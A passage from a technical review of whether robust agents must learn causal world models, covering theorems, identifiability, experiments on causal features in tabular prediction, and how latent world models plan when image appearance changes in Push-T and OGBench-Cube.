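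4. Repeat step 3 for many values of q and find where the spectator switches. Here the switch comes at 0.625, so p is 0.8.

For a large block the spectator starts with "short", so the experimenter mixes in an intervention that drags the block far. The spectator switches to "long" at q = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.6 for a short slide and 0.4 for a long one. Since 0.8 and 0.4 differ, size affects the slide. The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, finding its causes and then their causes.

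Regret makes the estimate of p less precise. A spectator with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimate can fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. If large blocks slid far with probability 0.78 instead of 0.4, the experimenter might not detect that size matters.

Suppose the spectator can see the table but not the block. In the robot's recordings, table colour was a clue to block size because the recording session influenced both. Betting by colour is sensible until someone repaints the tables at random. To bet well in both situations, the spectator has to know why colour and size were correlated. Richens and Everitt include stand-in variables like table colour in the model that a robust agent must learn. This differs from the rule that a world model should leave out spurious features, because an agent that always ignored colour would have some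 regret wherever colour still predicted size.

### What the theorem implies for trained networks

The theorem applies to agents that are already robust across many shifts. It does not show how to train such an agent or imply that adding a causal graph to a network will improve it. The result holds for any architecture, so an ordinary network that met the regret bound would also have learned the causal model. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn such a model, but they add that the agent still cannot learn a model that its training data leave undetermined.

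An agent needs much less causal knowledge to be robust only to new backgrounds. A spectator who always bets on "far" is unaffected by any repainting, despite knowing nothing about blocks. A more useful spectator, who can see the block's size, also does best by ignoring the table. Neither needs to know what determines a block's size or how the recording sessions differed. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

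The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the words "world model" in the paper's title. The proof shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains and uses such a model. Similarly, an economist can infer a utility function from a gambler's consistent bets even if the gambler never calculates one. The theorem therefore gives no direct evidence about what a latent state contains, which is what the hypothesis is about.

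Another objection in the post is that it is unnatural to tell the agent which intervention has occurred, since real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply in their paper that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) presents a planner for unknown shifts. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state.) The planner keeps probabilities over both the current state and the shift that may have occurred. The paper proves that the function giving the value of each such set of probabilities keeps the shape that standard POMDP planners rely on. However, the method starts from a causal model with separate variables, and an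 agent with only a camera would first have to learn such a model.

Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction on the agent's decisions mainly simplified the proof, and later work supports this. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result for agents whose actions affect the environment, and shows how to apply it to POMDPs. Its algorithm for extracting the model queries an agent that responds optimally to shifts, so the result still describes an idealised agent.

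### New goals require less than new environments

A related theorem concerns new goals rather than new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue long sequences of subgoals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other. If the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities.

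The method again relies on a forced choice. Suppose a push moves a block with an unknown probability, and the agent must commit itself to one of two goals: that at most k of the next ten pushes succeed, or that more than k do. An optimal agent picks "more than k" when k is small and changes its choice at k = 7 if the true probability is 0.7. For a transition with probability P, a goal sequence of length n and a failure rate δ relative to the best agent, the error of the recovered probability is at most

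√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.17 for 20 subgoals and 0.05 for 200. The bound is uninformative for a single subgoal (n = 1), and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

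Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, in a room with a block, its shadow and a fixed lamp, an agent needs to know only how its actions change the positions of the block and shadow together to reach any goal. The transition probabilities contain this information, but they generally do not determine whether the block moves the shadow or the shadow moves the block. If someone moves the lamp, the agent also needs to know the direction of causation. A world model can therefore support every goal in its training environment and still lack the knowledge needed to cope with a shift.

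Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent with a fixed, imperfect policy for each goal cannot keep any uniform success guarantee as goals become arbitrarily long. They therefore test one transition at a time. With 20 subgoals and the same P and δ as above, their bound on the error is 0.04 instead of 0.17. Their certificate compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

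*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of success on every goal with low average regret, and allows agents that choose at random. One of its theorems concerns memory. For example, a hollow and a solid block might look identical, although earlier pushes have shown which is which. The next push sends the hollow block far with probability 0.8 and the solid one with probability 0.2. An agent whose memory is in the same state in both cases wins 50% of its bets on how far the block will go, on average, while an agent that remembers the difference wins 80%. Low regret on such bets therefore requires the agent's memory to distinguish the two cases.

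Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test. The theorems also don't show that it must forget irrelevant details. An agent can remember the wallpaper as well as the type of block and still bet perfectly. To show that two good agents have equivalent memories, Nayebi has to assume that neither stores more than the bets require. Competence can therefore explain why a latent state contains causal variables, but not why it would leave out spurious ones.

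Camera images are partial observations, so what an agent must learn depends on how its goals are stated. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the hidden transition probabilities can be recovered even if every state looks the same to the agent, provided the goals are stated in terms of the hidden states. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, therefore recover the dynamics of the observations, using resets to put the agent in the same situation repeatedly.

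| Result | What the agent observes | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Some of the variables | Causal model of everything that influences the utility |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Full state or partial observations | Causal model, even if actions affect the environment |
| Richens and colleagues | Full state | Transition probabilities |
| Lu and colleagues | Full state | Probabilities of the transitions tested |
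| Nayebi | Full state or partial observations | Transition probabilities, or the predictions that the tests cover |
| Cifuentes | Partial observations | Hidden transition probabilities, if the goals refer to hidden states |
| Goyal and Yadav | Partial observations, with resets | Dynamics of the observations |

The theorems for partial observations can in principle apply to images, but none shows that training on images produces an agent competent enough to meet their conditions.

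### Two codes for the same images

A world model trained on images has to find the variables as well as the relations between them. The question of identifiability is whether the data can determine which variables and relations are right. Kori and Russo define a class of models as identifiable if any two models that imply the same data are identical or differ only in ways that do not matter for the task.

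Suppose the training images differ in two ways only, the position u of a block and the brightness v of a lamp. Across the images, both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and they are independent. One possible latent code stores u and v. Another stores

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

The numbers a and b are also independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. A decoder can compute u and v from them and produce exactly the same images. The two codes therefore fit every dataset equally well, and we can't tell which is right however many images we collect. Flexible neural decoders allow many more such codes, including nonlinear ones.

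A predictor that uses both a and b can be as accurate as one that uses u and v. But a method can't keep the causal variable and drop the spurious one by choosing between a and b, because neither is the position. A model that keeps only a can't distinguish brightening the lamp by two units from moving the block by two units, since either change raises a by 1.41.

Some ambiguity is harmless. In an example from Kori and Russo, two models store a red and a blue block in opposite slots, but make the same predictions and decisions if they also swap the actions that move each block. Changing the units of a variable is usually harmless too. Kori and Russo therefore specify which differences are acceptable for each part of a world model, instead of requiring an exact match. Their paper proposes definitions rather than a training method, and it assumes that no common cause is missing from the model.

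Even when an agent knows the variables, it may not know which causes which. If half of the blocks are small, the probabilities from the betting example give four kinds of recorded event: small and far (40%), small and short (10%), large and far (20%), and large and short (30%). These figures fit a model in which size affects the slide, but they also fit one in which the slide affects size, where 60% of slides are long and two thirds of the blocks with long slides turn out small. The two models' predictions differ only under interventions. If someone drags every block far, the share of small blocks stays at one half in the first model but rises to two thirds in the second. Richens and Everitt conclude that some transfer problems contain a hidden problem of causal discovery, which no amount of data from the training distribution can solve without further assumptions.

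### What actions and varied environments add

**Actions.** Recordings of someone else's actions can mislead a model, as in the example of the slippery table. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the policy that looks best in passive observations is worse than the one learned from experiments, however large the sample. An agent that acts for itself can also learn about the variables. If pushes change the block's position and never the lamp, each push changes one number in the code (u, v) but two in the code (a, b). Both codes still predict the images perfectly, so to prefer (u, v) the agent must also assume that each action affects only a few variables, which is one form of the assumption of sparse change.

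**Interventions.** Dimming the lamp while everything else stays fixed gives a pair of images that differ only in v. With enough such pairs, a model can learn which direction in its latent space corresponds to brightness. Interventions can also show which variables cause which, as dragging the blocks does in the example above. An agent's actions can do this only for variables it can change, which for most robots exclude the colour of the walls.

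**Several environments.** Suppose a second laboratory has a lamp whose brightness varies twice as widely. Position and brightness are still independent there, but a and b now have a correlation of −0.6, so a method that requires independent variables in both laboratories can reject the code (a, b). The second laboratory would not resolve the ambiguity if position also varied twice as widely there, because a and b would again be independent. Sparse change also helps when only the brightness differs, because one variable's distribution changes between the laboratories in the code (u, v), while both change in (a, b).

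Each remedy combines extra data with an assumption about how the world changes, and any theorem about it holds only where that assumption does. IFactor, a world model that separates controllable from reward-relevant parts of the state, has an identifiability result for groups of variables. A causal graph among latent variables, such as the one CausalVAE adds to a world model, means little unless the variables correspond to something in the scene.

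### How well latent models track simple physics

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) test whether trained image models meet a more basic requirement, which they call faithfulness. A latent world model is faithful if predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens, and if no two states of the environment share a latent state. The codes (u, v) and (a, b) can both be faithful, so faithfulness does not require separate causal variables.

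Their main measure, latent rollout consistency, compares a rollout with the encodings of the observations that actually followed the same actions. A score of 100% means a perfect match. Because a collapsed model can be easy to predict, the researchers also trained probes to recover positions and velocities from the latent states.

They first checked these measures on CartPole, using the true simulator as the planner's model and deliberately adding errors. When they added noise to the dynamics, the probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the reward fell. A good probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful for planning. When they corrupted the encoder instead, rollout consistency collapsed but the reward could stay high, so a low consistency score does not always mean poor control.

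The researchers then trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum, another balancing task, with four training runs per condition. None of the models solved the tasks by predicting the dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate after a few steps. LeWorldModel relies on its rollouts to plan, but they were not accurate enough.

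Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained versions on the simulator's state variables instead of images, to separate problems with vision from problems with dynamics. Rollouts from images deteriorated faster, and in CartPole they diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes recovered positions well from both kinds of input, with errors of 0–7% of a shuffled baseline in most conditions. Errors for velocities were 3–22%, and the models trained on images did much worse than those trained on state variables. Velocity is a causal variable in all three tasks, so the models trained on images represented a cause poorly even without distractors or a change in appearance.

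The high rewards do not contradict the theorem about general agents, because it applies only to agents that succeed on many long sequences of goals, and DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned one task at a time. The researchers suggest that training on a single task permits shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks hold predictive information that the dynamics model lacks. The test data may also have been unusually hard for these two models, because they came from random actions that covered a wide range of states, including some that an agent trained to balance a pole may seldom have visited.

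## Tests of causal features in prediction tasks outside reinforcement learning

In theory, a predictor that uses the causes of an outcome stays correct after a distribution shift if certain assumptions hold. Tests on tabular data can show how often real data meet those assumptions. A table already lists its variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, so no encoder has to find them in an image, and each test requires one prediction per case instead of a long plan. If causal features fail in these tests, the problem lies in the premise that they generalise better, rather than in vision or planning.

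### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal features with all available features on 16 classification tasks. Most of the tasks were to predict a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether they have diabetes, have a high income or voted in a US presidential election. The data fall into domains, such as regions or schools, and they kept at least one out of training. For income, the unseen domain was New England, and for unemployment it was people without a high school diploma.

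They sorted the features by hand, relying on published research and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus those that affect the outcome but may also depend on it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

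The diabetes task has 25 features. Four count as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet, which influence the risk of diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

The researchers trained up to 23 learning methods on each feature set, with 50 settings per method, and chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training domains and the unseen domain. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in every task. In seven tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that the models essentially always gave the most common answer.

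The causal models were generally no more robust either, in the sense of losing less accuracy in a new domain. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal ones. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, and they did so by giving the majority answer. In 15 tasks, the drops in accuracy with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

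The size of the gap varied widely across tasks. Nastl and Hardt plot the accuracy of each feature set in the unseen domain, along with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. All the plotted accuracies lie between roughly 82.5% and 83.5% for diabetes and between 95% and 96% for unemployment, so the choice of features made little difference for these two tasks. The range is about two percentage points for hospital deaths (87% to 89%) and about 20 for income (60% to 80%).

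In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in the unseen domain, even though models using only anti-causal features did no better than the constant baseline in the training domains. In two of the five tasks, those models did extremely badly in the unseen domain.

### How much depends on the labels

Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models, mostly to check whether errors in the hand-made labels could explain the result. Removing one feature at a time from the causal set produced a set that beat the full set of features in only one task. Adding one feature at a time to the arguably causal set left accuracy in the unseen domain about the same or raised it. They also drew 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, and again only one task had subsets that beat the full set. The findings also held under balanced accuracy, which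 doesn't reward always choosing the most common answer.

The exception was ASSISTments, in which the model predicts whether a student in an online learning tool will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, but its distribution differed greatly between the training schools and the unseen ones. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. One possible reason is a lack of causal support, since a model can't learn how hard a skill is if the training schools rarely tested it.

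Some independent evidence suggests that the causal labels are reasonable. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) presents a learning method that favours features with a stable relation to the outcome. The method chose features on six of these datasets without access to the causal labels. On four of the six, it picked more of the labelled causes than random selection would, while the ordinary version of the method did so on two.

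Nastl and Hardt also looked at which non-causal features were useful. Marital status helped predict income, the hospital helped predict sepsis, and opinions on political issues helped predict voting. They suggest that such features stand in for unrecorded circumstances, such as a person's economic situation or the kind of patients a hospital treats.

### Invariance methods against ordinary training

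Some methods look for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across training domains, so that causes don't have to be labelled by hand. Nastl and Hardt tried five such methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and most results fell between those of these models and those of ordinary models trained on only the causal features. The methods may have found features similar to the hand-labelled ones, or they may simply have predicted poorly.

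Algorithms designed to identify causes from data did little better. The invariant causal prediction method of Peters and colleagues selected any causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which relies on tests of statistical independence, selected some in four of 14. The only cause it selected for diabetes was high blood pressure, which is more plausibly an effect. In a preliminary trial on unemployment, another algorithm selected only one cause, being born in South Dakota.

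*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies over eight of the 16 tasks. It compares two ordinary learners, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network, with three methods designed for distribution shift. Group DRO minimises error in the training group where it is highest. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is the method Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. The table shows percentage accuracy in the unseen domains.

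| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which probably disadvantages methods that need careful tuning. However, Nastl and Hardt tuned their methods and still found no benefit.

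XGBoost gains 7.1 points when it uses all features instead of only the causal set, and 6.8 of those points come from adding the arguably causal features. Three of the other methods do slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features. Much of the apparent failure of causal features may therefore be due to the causal set being too small. The theory requires all the direct causes, and four features are unlikely to include everything that leads to diabetes. However, the arguably causal set isn't purely causal, because it contains features that the outcome also affects.

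Image classification shows a similar pattern. Nastl and Hardt cite experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no method designed to generalise to new domains consistently beat ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that most existing methods perform about as well as ordinary training on Wilds, a collection of tasks with real distribution shifts. Its own method, which draws on causal theory, improved on ordinary training in almost all the datasets tested. Methods motivated by causality can therefore outperform ordinary training, but they are not guaranteed to.

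### Did the labelled causes stay stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks do not meet the assumptions of the theory. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, a change in the relation between features and outcome, for the three tasks with the largest performance gaps between models using causal features and models using all features: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the features with the largest shifts were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured variables affect both the features and the outcome.

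They then show a case in which the causal feature wins. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r stands for the non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. In training s is 1. If s is also 1 in the test, a model with all the features predicts better. If s is −1, the relation between r and y has reversed, and the model that uses only x predicts better.

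Suppose r is a single variable, independent of x, with variance one, and that b and the noise variance are also one. The model with only x then has a mean squared error of 2 in both tests, while the error of the model with both features rises from 1 to 5. At intermediate values of s, the errors are 1 + s² and 1 + (1 − s)² respectively. The model with only x is therefore better once the relation loses more than half its strength (s < 1/2), even if the relation does not reverse.

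However, r appears in the equation that produces y. If that equation is read as a causal model, r is a cause whose effect changes, so the experiment shows the value of stable features rather than causal ones. The reply as a whole shows that the 16 tasks don't refute the theory, which gives no guarantee about features whose relation to the outcome changes. But it also replaces the advice "use the causes" with "use what stays stable", and the stable features in these tasks include many non-causes. Machlanski and colleagues also don't show a real dataset in which the causal set performs better once the labels are corrected.

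The size of the shift also mattered in Nastl and Hardt's simulations. They varied shifts in the outcome, the features and the confounders, and using all features worked best in nearly every case. Using only the causal features worked better only when the anti-causal features shifted strongly and nothing else shifted.

### Hidden confounders that differ between domains

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounding shift, in which an unrecorded confounder is distributed differently in each domain. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and who receives the stamps.

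Suppose robots push identical blocks at three sites, and nobody records how rough the floors are. Operators at sites with rougher floors use stronger pushes:

| Site | Average push | Average slide |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor | 2 | 40 cm |
| Medium floor | 4 | 30 cm |
| Rough floor | 6 | 20 cm |

At each site, one extra unit of push adds 10 cm to the slide. But if pushes vary little within a site, a line through the pooled data slopes downwards, as if pushing harder shortened the slide. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A model that uses only push therefore learns the wrong sign for its effect, even though push is a cause of the slide.

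Reddy and colleagues simulated data with this structure. Ordinary regression learned the reversed relation, and so did IRM, VREx and Group DRO. Adding summary statistics of each domain, such as the average of the observed feature, recovered the correct direction. In the block example, the formula

slide = 10 · (push − site's average push) + 50 − 5 · (site's average push)

fits all three sites. It also gives a sensible prediction for a fourth site, if the operators there adapt to the floor in the same way. A proxy for the confounder, meaning an observed variable that depends on it, improved the predictions further. A photograph of the floor could play this role. Its colour and gloss do not slow the block, but they may reveal how rough the floor is.

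*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) gives the reason in a formula:

P(Y | X) = E[P(Y | X, Z)], averaged over P(Z | X),

where X stands for the features, Y for the outcome and Z for the hidden confounder. Even if P(Y | X, Z) is the same everywhere, the average changes when the distribution of Z does.

Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem in support of learning a separate relation for each domain. It states that, under hidden confounding shift,

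I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, φ(X) the learned features and E the domain, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The first term on the right is the information that the features give about the outcome within a domain, and the second is the part of that information missing from the prediction. The equation holds only if the features are as informative within domains as in the pooled data, which isn't always true. For example, if push strength and slide depended only on the site, push strength would predict the slide well in the pooled data but not at all within a site.

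The evidence that hidden confounding explains the results on the real tasks is incomplete. Reddy and colleagues can't measure a hidden confounder directly, so they estimate the changes it would produce in the observed data, but other causes can produce the same changes. Their estimates of concept shift are implausible. For a yes-or-no outcome, this quantity cannot exceed one bit, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

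The basic mechanism doesn't depend on the theorem or on these estimates, and it explains how marital status or the choice of hospital could help in a new domain. But it does little to support the hypothesis that causal features generalise better, because the remedy is to keep informative features that are not causes. The success of XGBoost supports the same conclusion. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues attribute part of that success to an ability to infer groups in the data within which relations are stable despite hidden confounding.

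### What a few examples from the new domain can add

The models discussed so far had no outcomes from the new domain to learn from, but in practice people can often collect a few. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge still helps in that case. It studies linear regression with plentiful data from the old domain and n labelled examples from the new one.

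Causal knowledge enters as a list of M candidate feature sets that may have an invariant relation to the outcome. If someone knows the full causal graph and which variables have shifted, the list can be as short as one set. Without such knowledge, it contains every possible subset. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train one predictor for each candidate set on the old data.
2. Fit another predictor to half of the new examples alone, and discard the candidates that differ from it too much. If none remain, use this new predictor.
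3. On the other half, compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discard those far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing.

Let Δ be the smallest gap in target risk, meaning expected squared error in the new domain, between the best candidate and the others. If the best candidate is accurate enough, the procedure can match it when

Δ ≳ log(M) / n, or equivalently n ≳ log(M) / Δ,

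where ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". In words, the candidates must differ enough in the new domain for the available examples to tell them apart. There must also be a minimum number of examples, which grows with the number of features. Kostin and colleagues prove a matching limit for two candidates: if n is below a constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one.

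Their example, loosely based on skin cancer, has an outcome with two causes and two symptoms. The new domain shifts both causes and one symptom by an amount t, while the other, stable symptom keeps its relation to the outcome. For every t, a predictor that uses only the causes has a risk of 1, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 1/2. Using all four features gives a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. The table compares all features with the stable set (the two causes and the stable symptom).

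| Shift t | Risk with all features | Better choice | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | all features | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | all features | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | all features | 0.0067 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.78 | stable set | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | stable set | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The last column shows how the required number of examples scales, without the constant factor or the minimum. Near t = 1.2 the two predictors are almost equally good, so it takes many examples to tell them apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. Beyond that point the gap between them grows with t². Kostin and colleagues prove that this growth is typical of linear models in which the shift adds to the variables, which is why large shifts favour causal knowledge. The required number of examples grows slowly with the number of candidates. Considering all 16 subsets of the four features instead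 of two candidates multiplies log(M) by four.

In this example, the set with the stable symptom always predicts better than the causes alone, which beat all four features only when t exceeds about 2.4. Incomplete causal knowledge can also be worse than none. If only the first cause varied between the training domains, invariant causal prediction would return that cause alone, and the resulting predictor would fail when the second cause shifted.

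Three experiments on real data were broadly consistent with the theory. In a laboratory device with light sensors, the procedure achieved low error with only a few examples from a new setting, while the model trained on the old settings had the highest error. In data on the activity of ten genes, invariant causal prediction found no acceptable feature set, so the procedure had to consider all 512 subsets.

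In the third experiment, which comes closest to a world model's encoder, predictors estimated a lamp's brightness from camera images, using features from the pretrained vision network CLIP. Ordinary training, IRM and Group DRO produced very similar models, all with high error in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the expressive features and to a lack of variety among the three training settings.

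### What carries over to world models

World models also need a complete set of causes. A model that keeps too few variables can lose more accuracy from missing causes than it gains by dropping spurious features. Hidden confounders are also common in robotics, since a camera doesn't show friction or weight. If a floor's gloss is the only visible clue to how slippery it is, training the model to ignore surface appearance removes that clue.

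Tables also avoid some of the difficulties that a world model faces, such as having to learn which measurements represent the same quantity, which is left to the model's encoder. In an example that Nastl and Hardt discuss, Nestor and colleagues trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When a new information system changed the inputs in 2008, models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different measurements of the same quantity, held up well.

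Anti-causal features, which are effects of the variable being predicted, matter less in a world model. The model predicts the next state from the present one, and effects of the next state can't be visible yet. Non-causal inputs can therefore help only through their links to other variables.

Causal knowledge is also more valuable for planning than for prediction alone. In another example from Nastl and Hardt, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Asthma therefore predicted lower risk as long as that policy continued. A planner that used the same prediction to decide whom to treat at home would send asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The 16 tabular tasks don't test this because their predictions don't affect how anyone is treated.

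Non-causal features are usually less useful for prediction in tests of world models than in tabular datasets, where features such as marital status and medical symptoms often remain predictive in a new region or hospital. In many tests of world models, the experimenter recolours a canvas or plays an unrelated video behind the robot, so the background is irrelevant by construction. Ignoring it then does not reduce accuracy, and the disadvantage that Nastl and Hardt found for causal features may not appear. Ignoring non-causal features could still do harm in a real room, where the floor's appearance may help predict its friction.

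## How current world models perform when appearance changes

Several studies from 2026 measured how well world models plan when the appearance of their input images changes. Planning performance drops substantially even in very simple scenes, but the drops have more than one possible cause.

### Push-T and the stable-worldmodel platform

Push-T is a flat simulated world seen from above. A round blue agent pushes a grey T-shaped block across a white canvas, on which a pale green T marks a target position. The usual evaluation of JEPA world models uses an image as the goal, not the painted target. The experimenter takes one frame of a recorded episode as the start and the frame 25 steps later as the goal, so the goal is always reachable. The model has 50 steps to bring the agent and the block to where the goal image shows them. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts a trial as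 a success if the combined position error of agent and block is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal.

The stable-worldmodel platform, which Maes and colleagues released in May 2026, can change one property of a scene, such as colour, size, shape, mass or friction, and leave the rest alone. Each change lasts for a whole episode, so flicker cannot be the cause of a failure. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presented a first version in February and used it to study a single model, DINO-WM. An older benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite of 2021, varied backgrounds, colours and camera angles, but only in one family of control tasks.

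The later study compares three models. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their encoders from the Push-T recordings. DINO-WM takes its encoder from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on 142 million images, and learns only the predictor.

### Changing one property at a time

All three models learned from the same expert recordings in the original colours. The table shows their success rates in per cent after a single change. "Target" means the T painted on the canvas.

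| Changed property | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Target colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Target size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
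| Target angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Target position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Changing the canvas colour lowered the success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM by about 45 percentage points each, and changing the agent's colour lowered them by about 40. The rates for changed scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 trials. With 50 trials, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 points if the true rate is 12%. Chance can't explain a fall from 50.8% to 6%, but it could explain the difference between 6% and 12%, or DINO-WM's fall from 20% to 10%.

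The success rates in the "None" row are much lower than those in the standard evaluation, where LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. The standard evaluation takes its starts and goals from expert episodes, which resemble the training data. For the table, Maes and colleagues took them from episodes in which the agent had acted at random. Because these situations were unfamiliar, the three models' success rates fell by 43, 27 and 72 points before any colour changed. The table shows how recolouring affects models that are already working outside their training data, and the effect in expert episodes could be different.

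Changes other than colour also reduce success. LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 16% when only the agent's velocity changed. It averaged 13.5% over the four colour changes and 20.9% over the nine other changes. PLDM had a wider gap in the same direction (10.5% and 22.2%), while DINO-WM did slightly better under colour changes (16.5%) than under the others (11.3%). LeWorldModel and PLDM, which learned their encoders from Push-T alone, thus seem especially sensitive to colour, but they perform poorly under most changes.

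The painted target isn't part of the success criterion, which depends only on the goal image. Recolouring it still reduced LeWorldModel's success to 14%, and moving it reduced success to 32%. But the target always had the same colour and position during training, so it couldn't have correlated with anything or been a spurious predictor in the usual sense. The same is true of the white canvas. These changes test how the model handles unseen appearance, but they don't show what happens when a correlation from the training data breaks.

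A fixed background colour can still affect how an encoder finds objects. Maes and colleagues gradually changed the canvas colour from white and found that LeWorldModel's success stayed high for pale colours and green, but collapsed for stronger reds, blues and purples. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between objects and background, and that green did less harm because the painted target is green. When they placed irrelevant squares over the image, the models tolerated a few, but success fell quickly as the number grew.

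Results from a second environment suggest that changes to the whole scene reduce planning performance more than changes to single objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tests planning on OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

LeWorldModel still performed fairly well when the cube or arm changed colour or the cube changed size. A new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to close to 48%, the rate for random actions in that test. DINO-WM stayed near its usual success rate under all these changes. The Push-T results only partly fit the pattern that changes affecting more of the image do more harm. The canvas, which fills most of the image, fits it, but the small agent's colour mattered at least as much as the larger block's.

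### Prediction error and planning success

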